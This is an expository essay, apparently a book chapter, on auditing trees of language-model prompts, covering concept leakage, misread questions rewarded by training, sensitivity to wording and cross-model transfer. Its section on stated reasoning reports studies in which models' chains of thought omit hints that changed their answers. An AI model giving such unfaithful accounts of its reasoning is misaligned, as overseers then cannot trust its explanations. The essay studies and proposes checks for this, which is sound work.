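A person who objects to a decision about themselves has less to check than an auditor, usually about three answers with ACT. But showing that an early answer is wrong doesn't settle what the label should be. If a reviewer persuades the operator that the answer to question 1 should have been "no", the tree continues to question 3, which the program never asked about that review. The operator has to restart the program from the corrected answer, and the label may stay the same.

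Someone also has to be responsible for correcting wrong questions or answers. Grari and colleagues make contestability one of their aims, but warn that it works only where institutions or regulations give people a real way to seek a remedy. A bank could show a customer every question and answer on the path and still have no procedure for correcting any that are wrong.

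## Whether a node's answer follows from its question

A reader can see every question and answer on a path, but not how the model got from each question to its answer. Each answer comes from a neural network with billions of weights, and putting the network in a tree doesn't make those weights easier to read. Suppose the model answers "yes" to "Is there evidence of coughing up blood?" because the description sounds like a serious illness in general. The path looks the same as if the model had found that evidence in the description. On this view, a tree of prompts only replaces one opaque decision with several smaller ones. Grari and colleagues concede part of this, warning that ACT can still hallucinate and give inconsistent answers.

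### Are people any more transparent?

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* replies that turning raw signals into concepts always takes a complex process that nobody can read, even in people, since nobody fully understands how the brain does it. Wang and colleagues therefore leave that step to the language model and do the learning in plain language.

The reply is partly convincing. A doctor who notes "coughing blood" after reading a patient's description can't report what her neurons did, and nobody asks her to, because a colleague can check the note against the description. A prompt node's answer to an equally concrete question can be just as easy to check. The reply is less convincing for a question such as whether a complaint outweighs the praise, because two careful readers may disagree.

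It also fits LSPs less well than it fits question trees. A module in an LSP reads a list of conditions and returns a class label, so the opaque step includes both detecting the conditions and weighing them.

The comparison with people fails mainly because of how trees are trained. Training can select a question because the model misreads it in a helpful way, whereas a hospital doesn't choose the questions on a form by finding out which ones its doctors misread.

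### How training can hide a misreading

Tree prompting and ACT both choose questions by how well the model's answers separate the labels, whether or not the answers are true. They then label each leaf according to the examples that reach it. If the model consistently misreads a question, training therefore does not penalize the error, and the error can even improve the separation.

A node might receive 100 film reviews and the question "Does the reviewer mention the film's length?" Forty reviews mention it, half of them with approval, but the model consistently answers as if the question were whether the reviewer complains about the length.

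| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention the length | 20 | 20 |
| Model answers "yes" | 2 | 20 |
| Model answers "no" | 48 | 30 |

With correct answers, the question would be useless, because both groups would be evenly mixed and the impurity would stay at 0.50. With the model's answers, the "yes" group has an impurity of about 0.165 and the "no" group about 0.473, for a weighted average of 0.406. That is better than the 0.42 for question B in the earlier film example, so the algorithm would choose the misread question even if the model read question B perfectly.

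The "yes" leaf becomes "negative", the "no" leaf becomes "positive", and the node labels 68 of the 100 reviews correctly. A person who applied the same question by hand would get 50 right, no better than chance. Readers of the tree would also wrongly conclude that mentioning a film's length suggests a negative review. If the provider replaced the model with one that answers the question correctly, accuracy would fall to 50%.

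ACT's written feedback wouldn't reveal this, because it compares the answers only with the labels. If "yes" stands for negative reviews, all 18 misread reviews count as correct. People applying the written questions by hand, as human raters did with LSPs for pictures, could reveal the misreadings, but only in a large enough study.

### Guessing the label first

A model can also arrive at such answers by guessing the likely label from the whole text and then answering the question to match that guess. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that first score an input on a list of concepts, such as "black wings" for a picture of a bird, and then predict the label from the scores alone.

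Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example of the film's length, the true answers reveal nothing about the label, so the right side is 0. The model's answers reveal about 0.15 bits. The node leaks by this definition whether the model misunderstood the question or guessed the label, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

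*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage can be so severe that concept scores support good predictions even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. Some of the concepts it tested were arbitrary divisions of the data.

The closest parallel to a prompt node is an experiment by Debole, Passerini and colleagues in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). They asked a vision-language model yes/no questions about photos of celebrities, such as whether the person wears glasses, and trained a network to reproduce the answers. A simple classifier then predicted each celebrity's gender from the network's scores for 39 such concepts. For comparison, they trained a second network on human answers.

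To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most related to gender. They gave one classifier the true values of the least related concepts and another the network's scores for the same concepts, then added more concepts one at a time. If the scores predict gender better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. The average gap, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for the network trained on the model's answers and 0.41 for the one trained on people's. Both networks predicted gender equally well, with an F1 of 0.95, so their final accuracy did not reveal the difference. On a set of bird pictures, however, leakage was 0.02 and 0.10 respectively, so it depends heavily on the task.

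The networks in this experiment pass on finely graded scores, which can carry a lot of extra information, while a prompt node usually passes on only "yes" or "no". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes bottleneck models with the same restriction, which limits how much extra information they can pass on. But when a task has only two labels, one yes/no answer can still convey the whole label.

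ACT's training somewhat encourages leakage, because it starts from a question about the label itself and treats "yes" as a prediction of the positive class. A disguised request for the label would therefore score very well. But the answering model sees neither the label nor the rest of the tree, so it would have to infer from the question and the text which label is being predicted, which is easy for a film review but harder for text about a bank customer.

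Similarly, a teacher who likes an essay tends to mark its grammar, structure and ideas all a little too high, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models as the correlation that remained between scores for separate traits after adjusting for real differences between essays. On one set of essays, the median for the models was 0.19, while two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median for the models was 0.37, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. This supports Wang and colleagues' reply, at least for essays.

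A tree asks each question in a separate call, which probably helps keep the other questions from influencing the answer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a model's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same prompt, even when the text under review stays the same. Putting all of a tree's questions into one call would save money but lose this protection.

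Nobody appears to have published a leakage test on a tree of prompts. Grari and colleagues don't compare ACT's node answers with human answers, and neither do Wang and colleagues for LSPs. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) comes closest, because it considers fitting one decision tree to the true concepts and another to the model's scores, then comparing them. But the two trees can send different examples down their branches from the first split onwards, and then the branches can't be compared. An auditor would do better to keep one tree and change the answers at its nodes.

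Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage can be useful, because a list of concepts is hardly ever complete and a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. Leakage can make up for what the list omits. He proposes testing whether predictions improve when a person replaces the model's concept scores with the true ones. The film-length node fails this test, because true answers would lower its accuracy from 68% to 50%. Even leakage that passes is a problem for someone who wants to contest a decision, since part of the basis for the decision doesn't appear in any question.

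### The same text with another model

If the written questions determined a tree's behaviour, any competent model could run the tree with the same results. Morris and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for trees of few-shot prompts, but the questions in those trees aren't written out. Wang and colleagues tested programs with written rules. Three models each learned an LSP for the symbolic task DT-Hard, and each model then ran all three programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

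| Program learned by | Run by GPT-3.5 | Run by Gemini 1.0 Pro | Run by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.5 | 57.7 | 99.5 |

GPT-4's program was almost perfect when GPT-4 ran it, but wrong more than 40% of the time when Gemini ran it. The symbolic inputs can be interpreted only one way, so the weaker models must have misapplied the rules. A reader who followed the program correctly would often have predicted a different label from Gemini's.

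On DT-Hard, each program did best with the model that learned it. Those three pairings averaged 90.0%, and the other six averaged 74.5%. The gap was much smaller on two bird tasks (61.2% against 58.8%), and GPT-4's program for waterthrushes did better with either of the other models than with GPT-4. But most of the bird programs were only slightly better than guessing, so switching models could do little to lower their accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the programs are generally interpretable across models, which is generous given the DT-Hard results.

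These are old models, and more detailed text may also reduce the differences. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had small and large models grade the same exam answers. With an official answer and a points scheme to follow, they gave nearly the same scores, and the choice of model accounted for 0.2% of the variation. Without the scheme, scores rose and differed more between models. This suggests a conflict in the design of question trees. ACT keeps its questions short so that they are easy to read, but a short question leaves more for the model to decide.

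### Rewording and repeated runs

Even the same model may answer differently when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in several ways that a reader would hardly notice. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about three percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points.

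Phrasing a question as yes/no can itself change a model's answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts in several forms. For example, a neutral version asked whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and another asked "Is this clause valid?" In English, switching from the neutral version to yes/no increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option (here, "Void" or "no") by 31% to 203%. For GPT-4o, they rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394, so at least a quarter of its answers changed.

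Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that models lean towards "no" regardless of what "no" means. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" meant "valid", and all five models answered "no" less often than the neutral version would predict. Across the wordings, answers shifted away from the option that the neutral version always named first. Models may have chosen that option more often in the neutral version because it came first. The size of the shift is reliable, but its cause is unclear.

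Sensitivity to wording doesn't necessarily make a tree less accurate, because a finished tree always uses the same wording, and training fits its leaf labels to the answers that wording produces. But a reader's paraphrase of a question may describe a different classifier, and an auditor who rewords the question, even slightly, has to test the node again.

Some of the instability comes from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had models label each text using 64 versions of the prompt and measured how mixed the answers were by Gini impurity. Answers were often more mixed for texts that human labellers also disagreed on, although the pattern varied between models. So an unstable answer can be a sign that the question has no clear answer for that text.

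Repeating a call tests only whether the model gives the same answer to an identical prompt. The models in the LSP experiments ran at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a borderline text could take a different path the next time. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that when the prompt varies, a majority vote only partly stabilizes the final label. Stable answers aren't necessarily right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that bore little relation to human raters' scores.

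### Errors along a path

A path is a correct explanation only if every answer on it is correct. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, three answers in a row are all correct with a probability of

0.95³ ≈ 0.857

If errors at different nodes were independent, about one path in seven would contain a mistake. They probably aren't, since a confusing text can cause errors at several nodes. The share of paths without a mistake would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same texts, and 85% if no text had more than one.

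The loss in accuracy can be smaller than this. Two-label trees have many leaves with the same label, so a text sent down a wrong branch may still get the right label. If half of these texts did, and correct paths always led to the right label, accuracy would be about 93%. Leaf labels also compensate for consistent errors, as in the film-length example, and later modules in an LSP can correct earlier ones.

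None of this helps someone who reads the path as an explanation. In the example with 93% accuracy, half of the flawed paths end in a correct label, so checking labels would never reveal those paths. A tree's accuracy therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often its explanations are true.

### Separate questions and stated reasoning

The usual alternative to a tree is to have the model write out a chain of thought before its answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into separate ones makes the reasoning more faithful. They compared three methods on 1,200 questions from four tasks, using one model from the time of Claude 1.3.

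- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons freely and then answers.
- **Decomposition in one context:** the model writes subquestions and answers them in a single text.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model answers each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the answers.

One test inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, which should often change the final answer if the model uses that reasoning. Another test added a remark from the user in favour of a wrong answer, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the remark as an influence.

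| | Chain of thought | One context | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on both tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. In a third test, where the answer to every solved example in the prompt was "A", the methods hardly differed.

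A tree of prompts goes further in one respect, because ordinary code combines the answers and so the label has to depend on them. But each prompt node gives the model the entire text, whereas factored decomposition was probably protected from the user's suggestion because its subquestions didn't contain it. If an email includes the sentence "This is not spam", that sentence can influence every answer on the path.

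Recent reasoning models acknowledge outside influences more often than earlier ones did, but far from always. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Twelve open models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Earlier studies had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The numbers depend on who or what judges the reasoning. In related work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

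*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models, on tasks that included the film-review sentences of SST2. For most general-purpose models, removing a step hardly ever changed the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, with 74% to 88% of its steps necessary on five of six tasks. A removable step isn't always fake reasoning, because the task may be easy enough for the model to do without it. Still, asking the model to justify its answer at each node wouldn't show that the justification produced the answer. Rules written as code avoid this problem because the computer executes them exactly as written.

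### Checks an auditor could run

The most direct check is to have people answer the node's question. Two people read a sample of the texts that reached the node and answer without seeing the label or the model's answer. Their agreement with each other shows how clear the question is, and the model should agree with them nearly as often. The auditor should compare the results separately for each label, because an overall rate can look tolerable even when the errors are concentrated in one label. In the film-length example, the model gives the correct answer for 82 of 100 reviews, including all 50 negative reviews but only 32 of the 50 positive ones. Errors that depend so strongly on the label are a sign of leakage or of a misreading that training has incorporated.

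The auditor can then replace the model's answers in the tree with the human ones and see whether accuracy rises or falls, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's test. A full tree of depth four has 15 nodes, so 100 texts per node would require 1,500 answers from each person. The auditor could start with the root and the few other nodes that receive the most texts, which would require far fewer answers.

Swapping the answering model tests a node without human labels. The auditor should compare the two models' answers at each node, not just the final accuracy, which can stay the same even when the models mislabel different texts. Where the models disagree, the question is probably vague or one of them has misread it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models can make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised decision models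 and reports that both kinds were wrong in the same places. The auditor can also reword the question or reverse its meaning, since a reversed question should get the opposite answer.

A check for guessing has to remove the cues that the model could guess from. ACT leaves the class names out of its starting question, but rewriting the question can bring them back, and the rules in an LSP have to name the labels they return. Replacing the names with neutral symbols, as IL-Bench does, and running the same tree again shows whether the names affected the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether the verdict can be guessed from the wording of a grading criterion, without the text being graded. A node can be tested in a similar way by asking its question about a blank text, which shows the model's default answer.

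An auditor can also delete every mention of blood from the patients' descriptions. The answer to "Is there evidence of coughing up blood?" should then be "no" for everyone. If some answers are still "yes", and more often for patients with tuberculosis than for those with allergies, the model is basing its answers on which illness the patient seems to have.

A question that fails these checks may need only new wording. In the film-length example, "Does the reviewer complain about the film's length?" describes what the model already does. If the model gives the same answers to the reworded question, the node still labels 68 reviews correctly, and a person applying it by hand gets nearly the same result.
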